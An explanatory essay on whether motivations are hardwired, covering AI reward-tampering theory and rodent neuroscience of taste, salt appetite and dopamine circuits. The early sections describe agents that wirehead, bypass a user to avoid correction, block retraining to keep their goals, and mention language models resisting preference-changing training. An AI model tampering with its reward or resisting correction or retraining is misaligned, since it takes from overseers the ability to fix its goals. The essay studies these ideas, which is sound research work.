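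They compare three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions even after a change. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts how its changed self would act. In simplified notation, the value Q of an action is

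Hedonistic: Q = E[u(new) + γV(new goals)]

Ignorant: Q = E[u(now) + γV(present goals, present policy)]

Realistic: Q = E[u(now) + γV(present goals, new policy)]

Here E means the average over all possible outcomes, u is the score for the next moment, and V is the value of the rest of the future, discounted by γ as before.

Suppose a robot values cups of tea at one point each. It can keep this goal and make 10 cups, or adopt a goal that gives it 100 points whatever happens. If it adopts the new goal, it will make no tea, since nothing it does will affect its score.

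| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | Switches and makes no tea |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Either, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | Keeps the goal and makes 10 cups |

The ignorant robot predicts 10 cups either way because it imagines its present policy carrying on. If it happens to switch, it makes none.

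Everitt and colleagues use a chess program instead of a tea robot. Their program discovers a bug that lets it permanently set its utility to the maximum by typing in a command. They also keep all utilities between 0 and 1, so in their framework the robot's utilities would all be divided by 100, turning 10 and 100 into 0.1 and 1. This doesn't change any of the robot's choices.

The paper proves a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, no policy beats switching to a constant score of 1, the maximum. The total score can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and a constant score of 1 reaches this limit. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 10, while making tea, which scores 0.1 per step, totals only 1.

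The ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in a self-modification. It therefore has no motive to make or avoid the change, and could damage itself by accident.

The theorem about the realistic agent supports Omohundro. If the agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. Suppose the agent considers a successor policy that would act worse, by that function, in some situation that could arise. The agent foresees the worse actions and counts them against the successor, so keeping its present policy scores higher. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its program to run faster.

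Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", because they measure performance by the same utility function that the agent maximises. The theorem also covers only changes that the agent makes knowingly. Someone else, or a learning process that the agent doesn't control or understand, could still change its goals.

### Wireheading

The hedonistic robot resembles a common picture of a reinforcement learner, which tries to get as much future reward as possible. If it discovers that it can alter its reward circuit, it will predict more reward from doing so than from any useful work, so many researchers expect such learners to wirehead. Herd and colleagues trace the word to a 1969 story by the science-fiction writer Larry Niven, who meant applying an electric current to the brain's pleasure centres.

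A rat experiment by Olds and Milner in 1954 inspired the idea. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre quickly became addicted to pressing a button that switched on the current, and neglected food and sleep. The experiment shows how completely a direct signal can take over behaviour, but it doesn't show that an animal would choose such a signal in advance, because the rats had already felt the current when they began to want it.

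Herd and colleagues use a thought experiment to separate the two ways of choosing. Someone offers you an implant that would keep you in ecstasy, except during breaks to look after your physical needs, with none of the usual drawbacks of drugs. You should accept if you choose by your total future reward, but refuse if you choose by what would happen to your present goals, because you would stop pursuing them.

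According to Tomasik (2014), whether an agent would rewrite its own evaluation depends on when it evaluates utility. An agent that evaluates utility after an action can choose to rewrite its evaluation, while an agent that evaluates beforehand uses the old evaluation and sees what it would lose. Tomasik expects many agents to avoid wireheading, since some won't know how to do it and others will understand that it would defeat their goals. He calls this speculative and mentions having heard of AI programs that did wirehead.

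Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" more narrowly, for an agent that corrupts the reward or evidence it gets from its environment. They treat the hedonistic agent's change of goal as a separate fault, and consider it the most dangerous of the three. After the change, the agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its score, and people might struggle to stop it. Locking such an agent's goals would clearly be useful, but designers could also change how it plans.

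### Judging plans by the present reward function

In this second remedy, the agent predicts future states of the world and scores all of them with its current reward function. Everitt and three co-authors developed the remedy in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, later revised). They credit the basic idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for his "Gödel machines", hypothetical agents that can rewrite any part of their own code.

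S(t) is the state of the world at time t, and θ(t) is the settings of the reward function R at that time. A standard learner maximises the sum of R(S(t); θ(t)) over future times. An agent that follows Schmidhuber's principle at time k maximises the sum of R(S(t); θ(k)), so it judges future states by its current settings. It gains nothing from a plan that raises later rewards only by changing θ.

The co-authors illustrate the principle on a small grid, where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want the agent to gain a point for each diamond and lose one for each rock, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the mistake, though the agent can walk around the user to avoid the correction. It can also step on other squares that flip the reward settings for rocks and diamonds.

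Suppose the agent can bring in one rock and one diamond. A standard learner and two agents that follow Schmidhuber's principle behave quite differently:

| Agent | What it does | Final score by its own reward function | Final score by the designers' wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | Makes rocks and diamonds both worth a point, then brings in both | 2 | 0 |
| Plans for changes | Avoids the user and brings in the rock | 1 | −1 |
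| Ignores changes | Passes the user, gets the correction and brings in the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The second agent is the same as the realistic agent. It predicts that the correction would make it pursue diamonds, which would be a loss by its current reward function. In experiments, some language models have already acted to prevent training from changing their preferences.

The third agent plans as though its present reward function would guide all its future actions. The prospect of a correction therefore doesn't affect its plans, so it has no reason to bypass the user. The ignorant tea robot reasoned the same way, which was a fault because it could ruin itself by accident. Here, the same failure to anticipate changes lets the user correct a mistake. The co-authors say that the better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change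 it.

Neither design stops an agent from giving its own reward function misleading input. In an example from Herd and colleagues, an agent that values rabbits might build a simulation full of fluffy bunnies instead of caring for real ones. If its present reward function responds to sensor readings, the simulation can score well without any change to the goal. Locking the reward circuit doesn't prevent this, just as locking a sugar circuit doesn't stop it from responding to sweetener.

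Herd and colleagues' concern about how much computation it takes to work through every chain of consequences also applies here. An agent with ten options at each of six steps would have to predict the outcomes of a million sequences. They note that people may use stored estimates of how much reward a situation tends to bring even when deciding which branches of a plan to consider.

Stored estimates also offer less protection against wireheading. A person who has enjoyed many new pleasures may have come to value the idea of a new pleasure, so a wireheading implant could appeal to them before they try it, even though it would defeat most of their other goals.

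As a compromise, Herd and colleagues suggest that an agent could use stored estimates to choose its thoughts but fully predict the results of an action before taking it. This would require less computation, since most thoughts never lead to action. But the final check would still depend on how well the agent understands itself. If it failed to foresee that a software update would change its motives, it would be in the same position as the ignorant tea robot. Herd and colleagues conclude that preventing an agent from hacking its motives seems possible in principle but may be prohibitively difficult in practice.

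### When a change of goals pays

One assumption behind the results on reward tampering is that the agent's reward function is private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can see the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, describe many situations in which an agent with visible goals would better achieve its current goals by adopting different ones.

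In one example, two agents must divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. If one of them visibly changes its goals so that it would find any share below $80 terrible, the other will probably accept $20. The change then serves the first agent's old goal of making money. If both agents make the change, neither gets anything.

Suppose two ordinary bargainers take $50 each, and let p be the chance that the opponent has already become a hard bargainer. An agent that changes its goals expects 80(1 − p) dollars, and one that keeps them expects 50(1 − p) + 20p. Changing has the higher expected payoff whenever p is below 0.6.

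If the opponent can see the agent's goal, the agent can't succeed by keeping its old goal and only acting like a hard bargainer. The opponent knows that the agent would rather take $20 than nothing, so the threat fails. Promises can fail in the same way. An agent might offer Alice a reward for treating it well, but once she has done so, the agent has no reason to give her the reward. If she foresees this, she won't cooperate, so the agent can gain by making itself want to keep its word.

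Miller and colleagues identify three conditions that will probably account for most cases in which an agent changes its own goals. The agent must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its goals at least partly. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would not care how others treat it, so it would probably keep its goals. The argument that an agent will preserve its goals therefore depends on its circumstances as well as its intelligence.

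A series of changes can also turn an agent against its original goal. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips allies itself with one that wants thumbtacks, and each adopts both goals so that they can trust each other. A powerful third AI then threatens war unless they both come to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. They agree because, by their shared goals, the extra thumbtacks they could make in a larger alliance outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The first AI now works against the only thing it originally wanted, although each change served the goals it had at the time.

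It could have avoided this by adopting, along with its taste for thumbtacks, a strong aversion to any further change that it would have rejected under its original goal. Miller and colleagues point out that the ability to change goals can also make an agent harder to trust. A thumbtack AI may not trust a partner that could easily lose its new taste for thumbtacks in the next change, and allies may fear that the partner will revert to its old goal. An agent might therefore want to lock its goals for a reason unrelated to wireheading.

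Miller and colleagues don't count wireheading as an exception to goal preservation. If a machine stops pursuing its goal in order to raise a number in its memory, they say, we were mistaken about the goal, which was the high number all along. This saves the principle by using the agent's later behaviour to determine what its goal was. Someone who always answers this way can't discover a counterexample, and neither can a neuroscientist who redraws the boundary of the reward circuit whenever she finds a plastic synapse.

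### Learners that do not aim at reward

Byrnes thinks a brain-like learner need not resemble the hedonistic agent, because learning from reward doesn't automatically make reward the goal. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he divides such a learner into a planner with desires and a simple process that edits those desires. Like the correction signals after the first bite of prinsesstårta, this process raises or lowers the desirability of whatever the planner is thinking about. The planner judges plans by its current desires and can't use the reward function to evaluate a plan it hasn't tried.

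For such a planner to want reward itself, it would need a concept of its own reward signal, and the demon would have to make that concept desirable. Byrnes gives two reasons why the concept may get little credit. First, credit may go mainly to whatever came slightly before the surprise, which favours the cause of a reward over the signal. Second, whatever predicts a reward first tends to keep the credit. A child learns early on that candy predicts reward, and only much later that certain signals in the brain do too. By then candy already predicts the reward, so no prediction error remains to make the signals desirable. This is the blocking effect that kept the sugar animal from learning about the tone.

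Byrnes illustrates the result with cocaine, which he has never taken. He knows that it would cause very intense feelings, but the thought of taking it hardly appeals to him. Reading about the drug has not retrained the parts of his brain that evaluate plans, though taking it might. He expects brain-like machines to have at most a weak drive to wirehead, because they will also have learned to want many other things. With such a drive, they would want more reward when other things are equal.

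Byrnes's indifference to cocaine suggests that merely knowing about a reward doesn't create a strong desire for it, whereas Herd and colleagues suggest that past pleasures can make an untried pleasure attractive. Both could be true of different people. Some people do seek out a drug they have never taken, though curiosity or the company of friends might also explain that. We can't infer from one person's introspection how strong such a desire would be in a machine.

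Even if Byrnes is right about wireheading, his learner has another reason to interfere with itself. The demon keeps editing the planner's desires, and a planner that understood this would by default want to sabotage the demon, for the same reason that the chess robot resists checkers. Byrnes sees one possible way to avoid this, which is for the planner to come to value the demon's continued work.

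### Refusing to change and being unable to learn

A planner that would sabotage its own learning process must have a motivational system that can learn, since otherwise it would have nothing to sabotage. So an agent's refusal to change its goals doesn't show that the underlying circuits can't be trained.

Everitt and colleagues don't count ordinary learning as a modification of policy, because they define a policy as a rule that takes the agent's whole history as input. A learner can therefore follow one policy for life while its responses to particular situations change. Their utility functions also take the whole history as input. By the same reasoning, a reward circuit with plastic synapses and a fixed learning rule could count as one unchanging utility function.

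Suppose the tea robot's owner plans to train it to make coffee, and it can make 10 cups of either drink. If its goal is to make tea, it predicts that it will make none after the training, so allowing the training scores 0 and blocking it scores 10. If its goal is to make whichever drink its training up to that point favours, both options score 10, and it has no reason to interfere. The same synapses could be plastic in both robots. If coffee were quicker to make, the second robot might seek out the training, which is the kind of manipulation that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

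The first robot might go further and switch off its own ability to learn new goals. Everitt and colleagues expect this of a realistic agent whose utility function would otherwise change as it learns. The agent's motivational system would then be untrainable, but only because the agent chose to make it so, perhaps while its goals were still half formed. This is a reason to expect some intelligent machines to lock their goals, and for designers to worry about which goals those would be. It doesn't show that a machine must have locked goals to be intelligent.

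An agent can also be unable to change its goals even if it has no desire to keep them. If a machine with an immutable cost module had to divide the $100, it might see that different motives would get it more money and still be unable to adopt them.

Animals and people can learn new motivations much more easily than they can refuse them, as the unchosen aversion to oysters showed. People can foresee some changes in themselves but have little direct control over them. Byrnes wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate. He would mind very much if his hypothalamus and brainstem gradually made him stop loving his children, but his objection alone wouldn't prevent it.

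## What animal brains show

Most experiments on whether experience can alter the hypothalamus use rats and mice. Neuroscientists can't observe an animal's reward function directly, so they infer it from how the animal reacts to a taste, what it works for, and how its neurons respond and connect. One of these measures can change while another stays the same, so it matters which ones an experiment used.

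### Taste reactions without a forebrain

Some of the best evidence for a fixed core comes from how rats react to tastes. In the 1970s, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren put a tube into rats' mouths, delivered tiny amounts of sugar, salt, acid or bitter quinine, and analysed videotapes of the reactions frame by frame. Grill (2014), in *Ingestive Classics*, describes two stereotyped patterns. Rats that tasted sugar made licking movements and swallowed. Rats that tasted enough quinine made very different movements, all of which pushed the liquid out of the mouth.

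Rats react differently to some tastes almost from birth. *Behavioral displays to gustatory stimuli in newborn rat pups* describes tests on 90 pups in their first four days. Five judges, who didn't know which liquid a pup had received, agreed that certain reactions went with particular tastes. The pups had already drunk milk, but they had almost certainly never tasted quinine.

Grill and Norgren (1978), in *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, went further and disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem, so that the cortex, the basal ganglia and even the hypothalamus could no longer control the rat's face. The rats still reacted to tastes as intact rats do, and after going without food they swallowed a taste that they had rejected when full. So the lower brainstem alone can combine a taste with the state of the body and produce a suitable reaction.

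But a reflex alone doesn't motivate an animal to seek something. In *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats* (1978), Grill and Norgren compared 10 rats with this operation to 12 intact rats. Apart from grooming, the operated rats did nothing unless disturbed, and they didn't look for food. Their brainstems could still evaluate tastes, but the rats could no longer use those evaluations to pursue anything.

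Grill and Norgren also studied 10 rats that had kept the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, but lost everything above and in front of it. These rats had more working brain than the others, yet they rejected every taste, including sugar. Grill infers that areas further forward can influence which reaction the brainstem produces. An intact innate circuit can therefore respond differently because of signals from the rest of the brain.

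### A sudden appetite for salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, tested how an innate response to salt combines with learning. They taught 12 rats that whenever a certain metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube would squirt water three times as salty as the sea into their mouths. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third lever signalled nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

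After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the bodily signals of severe salt deficiency. The rats had presumably never been in this state before. The next day the salt lever came out again, but without salt water. The rats approached it as soon as it first appeared that day, and they sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day.

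The rats' interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they went on ignoring the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them keener on all levers. Robinson and Berridge accept that training with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to see a lever as attractive. The rats did not taste the salty water in their new state until later that day, when they showed about 40 times as many signs of pleasure as on any previous day. When their sodium levels returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted such salty water again in the meantime.

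The result is awkward for the simplest account of learned value. If a rat stored only a negative number for the salt lever, it would have to taste the salt again, find it pleasant, and correct the number step by step. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rat remembers what the lever leads to, a taste of salt, and works out afresh how attractive that taste is now. They describe this with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). If we leave out rewards further in the future, it comes to

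wanting = r + log κ

Here r is the value the rat has learned for the cue, and κ (kappa) is the current state of the rat's motivational system. Normally κ is 1, and since log 1 = 0, the learned value is unchanged. If r is −1 and the need for salt raises κ to 20, wanting becomes about −1 + 3 = 2, and the rat approaches the cue it used to avoid. Because wanting for the sugar lever did not rise, κ must apply only to cues for salt, and the rat must still know which lever signals salt.

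Similar results came from experiments in which rats tasted salt mixed with something sour or bitter. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, when these rats later needed salt, they drank the sour or bitter liquid by itself, before they had ever tasted salt while needing it.

Dopamine neurons also respond to salt depending on how much the body needs it. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, their activity fell below its usual level when rats tasted a salty solution under normal conditions. After sodium depletion, the same solution produced larger peaks than sugar did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models such responses with a reward rule that takes the body's need as an input, so the rule doesn't have to change.

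All this is good evidence that rats are born with a rule that makes salt attractive when they lack it. Byrnes agrees, though he thinks another explanation is possible but less likely. The rats may occasionally have been slightly short of salt while eating food with a little salt in it, and their learned values may have generalised from those meals.

The salt experiment also counts against the strict version of hardwiring, which allows no trainable synapse to send input to the reward circuit. The rats' ancestors never encountered a metal lever that signalled salt. If an innate circuit made the lever attractive, some learned connection must have carried the prediction of salt to that circuit.

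### Rewards that a rat must first try

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found what looks like the opposite result with thirst. Their hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices, so that the rats could learn nothing new from the results. Sugar water would have suited the thirsty rats better than pellets, but they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

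Other rats first had sessions in which they received sugar water and pellets without having to work for them. Rats that were hungry during these sessions later behaved like the rats in the main experiment, but those that had been thirsty later pressed the lever much more often than they pulled the chain. The rats had to drink sugar water while thirsty before they would work harder for it in that state. Psychologists call this incentive learning.

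The difference doesn't come only from salt and thirst. Robinson and Berridge mention earlier experiments in which salt-deprived rats didn't work for salt until they had tasted it while deprived. They suggest that a cue can bring back the sensation of saltiness, which the brain then evaluates according to current need. Choosing an action, they suggest, often relies instead on a memory of how good its result used to be, and the rats in those experiments had only a bad memory of strong salt.

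Byrnes gives more weight to timing. In the salt-lever experiment, the taste followed the cue immediately, whereas a rat that pressed the lever for sugar water still had to walk to a tray and open a flap. He proposes that learned predictions of a particular taste are strong only shortly before the taste, while a general prediction of "good" or "bad" can occur much earlier. The innate circuits, which respond to thirst, would then receive too little information about the drink to change the rat's decision at the lever.

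Balleine's 1992 data fit this explanation. Rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but they didn't open the flap to get the food. Their current state controlled whether they opened the flap, the action closest to eating, but had little effect on the lever pressing that came before it.

In a 1983 study, Dickinson and a colleague put salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, a lever opened the salt-water door while the other door opened by itself. For the rest, this was reversed. When the rats later lacked salt and the lever no longer opened a door, both groups pressed it equally often, but more than they would have without the need for salt. The need had apparently made them more active where they expected salt, without directing them to the action that used to produce it.

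Incentive learning clearly changes what a rat works for, but that is no reason to think the reward function has changed. Sugar water may have been equally rewarding to every thirsty rat from the first sip, and the rats with experience had learned to anticipate that reward. When other experimenters used weaker sugar water, thirsty rats didn't need the experience, and Dickinson and Balleine confirmed this. They suggest that weak sugar water tasted much like the ordinary water the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

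### Synapses that change with hunger, fighting and salt loss

Neuroscientists can't tell from behaviour alone whether the innate circuits are plastic, but they can examine the circuits' synapses. The hypothalamus contains neurons that make a substance called AgRP and drive hunger. When experimenters activate these neurons, mice quickly start to eat voraciously. Adult mice whose AgRP neurons are destroyed stop eating and starve.

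Fasting changes the connections onto the neurons that drive hunger. *Plasticity of the Melanocortin System* (Nuzzaci, Laderrière and colleagues, 2015) reviews experiments in rodents in which a fast of about a day added excitatory synapses to these hunger neurons and inhibitory ones to neighbouring neurons that suppress appetite. Ghrelin, a hormone that rises during fasting, promotes the change at the hunger neurons. Leptin, a hormone from body fat, reverses the change when the animal has eaten enough. In mice that could not make leptin, injecting it altered the connections within six hours.

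Fasting also rewires another group of neurons in the hypothalamus, which make hypocretin and help keep animals awake and looking for food. *Neural plasticity in hypocretin neurons* (Gao and Hermes, 2015) describes a comparison between mice that had fasted for 12 hours and littermates that had eaten. The fasted mice had more excitatory synapses on these neurons and received excitatory signals more often, while the inhibitory signals were about the same. Giving the mice leptin during the fast prevented the change, and feeding them afterwards reversed it.

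These neurons are not hardwired if "hardwired" means that synapses never change with experience. But fasting changed how hungry the mice were, not which things satisfied their hunger. In the formula μ × r, the synapses seem to help set μ, the animal's current need. They also pass the test of restoring the earlier state, because a meal returns them to roughly where they were. Shuvaev and colleagues' simulated agents adapted to changing needs with fixed synapses, while mice apparently adapt partly by rewiring theirs.

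However, when Nuzzaci and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had shown that the new synapses made fasted animals eat more. The closest evidence came from mice on a fatty diet. Removing a molecule that synapses need for this kind of growth prevented the rewiring, and the mice took longer to return to normal eating. But the removal affected the whole hypothalamus, so other changes there might have caused the delay.

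Some effects of experience last after the need has passed. Rats that have been sodium-depleted before drink more salt water when depleted again than rats depleted for the first time. *Signal Transduction of Mineralocorticoid and Angiotensin II Receptors in the Central Control of Sodium Appetite* (2021), a review, reports that sodium depletion alters the branches of neurons in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. This may be one lasting trace of the episode, but the striatum also stores learned predictions, so we can't tell from it whether the innate salt rule has changed.

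Experience can also reduce salt appetite. In *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014) let rats drink salt water for 24 hours and found that their preference for salt changed strongly afterwards. Neither dehydration nor a day of salty food had this effect. Drinking the solution therefore seems to matter, but the rats may simply have learned something about its consequences. Measuring how much they drink can't distinguish that from a change in how rewarding the taste is.

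Fighting provides a clearer case of a lasting change in the hypothalamus. In male mice, repeated victories strengthen excitatory synapses in the ventromedial hypothalamus, an area that can trigger attacks, and the winners then attack more readily. This change outlasts the fight and occurs in a part of the brain that Byrnes treats as hardwired.

Evidence from sexual experience is harder to interpret. In *Micro and macro structural brain plastic changes induced by sexual experience in male rats*, Mier-Quesada, Gaytán-Tocaven and colleagues (2025) divided 30 sexually inexperienced males into three groups. Over ten weeks, two groups gained sexual experience in different ways, while the third spent time in empty mating cages. A protein that marks synapses changed in the dopamine system and the areas connected to it, mainly in the group that could choose between a female and a male every week.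 But those areas include the striatum and the hippocampus, which are expected to change with learning. The experienced rats also had company that the others lacked, so sex may not have caused every difference.

### When sugar becomes disgusting

Hunger and aggression can grow stronger without the animal wanting anything new. Conditioned taste aversion, by contrast, reverses the animal's reaction to a particular taste. If an injection of lithium chloride makes a rat feel sick after it tastes sugar, the rat later avoids sugar. According to Grill, its mouth movements also change. Before the sickness it licks and swallows the sugar, and afterwards it pushes the sugar out with the same movements it would make to quinine.

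Animals can learn to avoid a food without becoming disgusted by it. In a 1983 experiment, Pelchat, Grill and colleagues gave different groups of rats sugar followed by lithium chloride, an electric shock to the feet, or lactose, which upset the lower gut. All three groups avoided sugar to a similar extent. Only the rats given lithium chloride showed disgust when the experimenters put sugar into their mouths, while the others licked and swallowed it as before.

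People report a similar difference. Those who felt nauseous or vomited after eating a food tend to find it unpleasant, while those who had cramps or diarrhoea eat less of it but still like the taste. In terms of the sugar animal, a rat that avoids sugar after a shock has learned that sugar predicts something bad, whereas nausea also changes how the rat reacts to the taste itself.

This makes taste aversion one of the best candidates for learning inside a reward circuit, but results from rats without a working forebrain weaken the case. Grill and Norgren repeatedly gave these rats a new taste followed by lithium chloride. The rats kept accepting the taste, while intact rats learned to reject it. So the lower brainstem can produce the disgust reaction, but it can't learn by itself when to produce it.

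The learned change could lie in the forebrain, which would send a disgust signal to an unchanged brainstem whenever the rat tasted sugar. Or the forebrain might permanently change synapses in the brainstem. An experimenter could help distinguish these possibilities by teaching intact rats the aversion and then disconnecting the forebrain. If the rats still rejected sugar, the brainstem must have stored at least part of the change.

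Dickinson once experienced this himself. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and vomited that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he came near the stalls, and when he put a piece in his mouth he gagged. He had still relied on the old value of watermelon when he made his plan, although his reaction to the fruit had already changed.

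### Plastic connections to the dopamine system

If learning can change synapses on the pathways to dopamine neurons, it can change the error signal that trains the rest of the brain. One of these pathways runs through the lateral habenula, a small structure near the middle of the brain whose neurons indirectly suppress dopamine neurons when active.

*ANN-like Synapses in the Brain Mediate Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) describes neurons projecting from the basal ganglia to the habenula that each release both an excitatory and an inhibitory transmitter at the same synapses. Most synapses can only grow stronger or weaker, but these might switch from mainly exciting the habenula to mainly inhibiting it.

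To test this, Li and co-workers made the neurons sensitive to light, so that they could activate the same cells in a living mouse and later in slices of its brain. At first, activating the cells had almost no effect on dopamine. But as the experimenters repeatedly followed the activation with water, it gradually began to raise dopamine and make the mice lick in anticipation. When they replaced the water with a mildly unpleasant puff of air to the eye, both responses weakened and then disappeared.

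The brain slices gave more mixed results. The researchers found no clear difference in the synapses when they compared all the mice that had received water with all those that had received air puffs. Only in mice from days when the outcome had just switched were the synapses different, being more inhibitory after a change from air puffs to water and more excitatory after the opposite change. The balance of inhibition and excitation also matched how dopamine responses had changed in roughly the last 20 minutes. This fits a fast form of learning, but the evidence would be stronger if the difference had appeared in the full comparison.

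The activation had no natural meaning for the mice, so evolution can't have prepared them to find it good or bad. These experiments are therefore good evidence that learning can change an input to the dopamine system. But the activation's effect disappeared once it stopped leading to water, as a prediction's effect should, so the experiments don't show that it became a new innate reward. The plastic synapses behave like part of V, the learned value in the formula for the prediction error, and not like part of r, the reward.

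Drugs can change the connections to dopamine neurons more directly. In mice, a single dose of cocaine strengthens excitatory synapses on these neurons for several days. The neurons then respond more strongly to whatever excites them, but this change doesn't by itself determine which things are rewarding.

### What is hardwired in the dopamine circuit

A recent finding seems to strongly support hardwiring. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports on mouse experiments that Campbell and colleagues released as a preprint in October 2025. The researchers wanted to find the neurons that calculate the prediction error. They let mice smell an odour and then used light to stimulate the ends of dopamine neurons in the nucleus accumbens. They didn't use water as the reward because it activates many parts of the brain.

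Over time, D1 medium spiny neurons in the striatum responded more strongly to odours that came before the stimulation, much as they do when an odour predicts water. Campbell and colleagues then stimulated these D1 neurons directly. Dopamine neurons fired a burst and, after a delay, became less active than usual.

This delay lets the circuit do the subtraction in the formula δ = r + γV(next) − V(now). Suppose the activity of the D1 neurons represents value. When the light that predicts sugar comes on, value rises from 0 to 1, and the quick burst gives 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. One step later, the delayed inhibition subtracts 1. The error is then 0 if sugar arrives, because its reward of 1 cancels the inhibition, and −1 if it doesn't. These errors match those of the sugar animal after long training.

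Campbell and colleagues found similar responses in mice that had received neither odour training nor stimulation of their dopamine neurons. Naoshige Uchida, who leads the team, concludes that the circuit can compute the error before any learning. The result shows that the mice didn't need this training to acquire the wiring. It doesn't strictly prove that the wiring is innate, because the untrained mice had already learned other things.

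The way the circuit compares one value with the next therefore seems to be fixed. The values are learned, since the D1 neurons learned to respond to the odours. The experiment can't show what counts as reward, because the experimenters replaced the natural reward with light. The same subtraction would work whether r came from an innate sugar circuit, a plastic one, or a laser. The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value in the first place.

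The wiring may also set how patient an animal is. In this circuit, the strength of the burst relative to the inhibition acts as the discount factor γ. If experience can change that balance, it could make an animal more or less impulsive without changing its rewards.

Other researchers have reservations about the finding. Kauê Costa points out that Campbell and colleagues measured changes in the mice's facial expressions but not in their choices. He adds that other brain regions could still have contributed because the mice were awake. Vijay Namboodiri, who has proposed a different theory in which dopamine marks the likely causes of important events, says the results don't completely rule it out. These reservations matter little to the question of whether motives must be hardwired, because neither theory explains where an event's importance comes from.

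### Rewiring rules and learning algorithms

Byrnes accepts that the hypothalamus and brainstem change with experience but attributes the changes to rewiring rules specified by genes. Each rule changes a particular circuit in a particular way after a particular experience. For example, each time an animal wins a fight, a rule might strengthen the synapses that trigger attack. By contrast, a general learning algorithm, like the one he ascribes to the cortex, can come to represent things that no gene refers to, such as debt or soy sauce.

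An experimenter could distinguish a learning algorithm from a simple rewiring rule by adding a stimulus that evolution could not have anticipated. Suppose a tone sounds whenever a mouse wins a fight. A simple rewiring rule would make the mouse more aggressive whether or not it heard the tone. A learning algorithm could make the tone itself trigger an attack. The experimenter would also have to locate the changed synapses, because another part of the brain could learn about the tone and send the result to an unchanged attack circuit.

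It would also help to know how many separate changes a circuit can store. If experience can only turn aggression up or down through ten levels, the circuit has ten possible states. If experience can mark each of 20 flavours as good, neutral or bad, the circuit has 3²⁰ possible states, or about 3.5 billion. The genes may specify the learning rule in both cases, but in the second the animal's experience determines nearly all of the outcome.

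The animal experiments fall at different points between these extremes:

| Experience | What changes | Can an arbitrary stimulus gain a new effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Fasting | Strength of hunger | Not in these experiments |
| Winning fights | Readiness to attack | Not in these experiments |
| Repeated salt loss | Strength of salt appetite | Not in these experiments |
| Sickness after a new taste | Reaction to that taste | Yes, but the disgust depends on the kind of sickness |
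| Water or air puffs after artificial stimulation | Dopamine response to the stimulation | Yes |

Rewiring rules could explain the findings on fasting, fighting and salt loss fairly well. The results of the habenula experiments look much more like the work of a learning algorithm, because the same artificial signal could start raising dopamine and later stop. A defender of the hardwired view can still say that these synapses store predictions and so aren't part of the reward circuit. That may well be correct, but it has to be justified by how the synapses behave and not just by the fact that they are plastic.

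Taste aversion is learned, but within limits. A rat can learn to be disgusted by many new tastes, which a rule with one adjustable setting could not explain, but nausea produces this learning and a foot shock does not. Byrnes attributes the aversion to learned predictors of nausea in the amygdala and the insula, a part of the cortex. Both belong to his learning subsystem. The hardwired part would then respond to a prediction of nausea with disgust, without changing itself.

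Byrnes is less sure of the details. He had used Dickinson's experience with watermelon to argue that learned predictions of nausea don't extend far into the future. In January 2026 he noted a problem with this argument, which is that after gagging on the fruit, Dickinson would probably have felt sick at even the thought of it. Byrnes suggests that one set of nausea predictors may have taught another. If he is right, taste aversion involves several stages of learning before any signal reaches the innate circuit, and an experimenter who saw only the rat's face could easily misjudge where the change occurred.

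Reward circuits are trainable, even if we distinguish rewiring rules from learning algorithms. A synapse that grows stronger after a victory, and stays stronger, has changed through experience. It could still be true that experience can change these circuits only in ways the genes prescribe. This weaker claim would rule out many changes. For example, a rule that adjusts only the strength of hunger can't make a rat find a lamp as rewarding as food.

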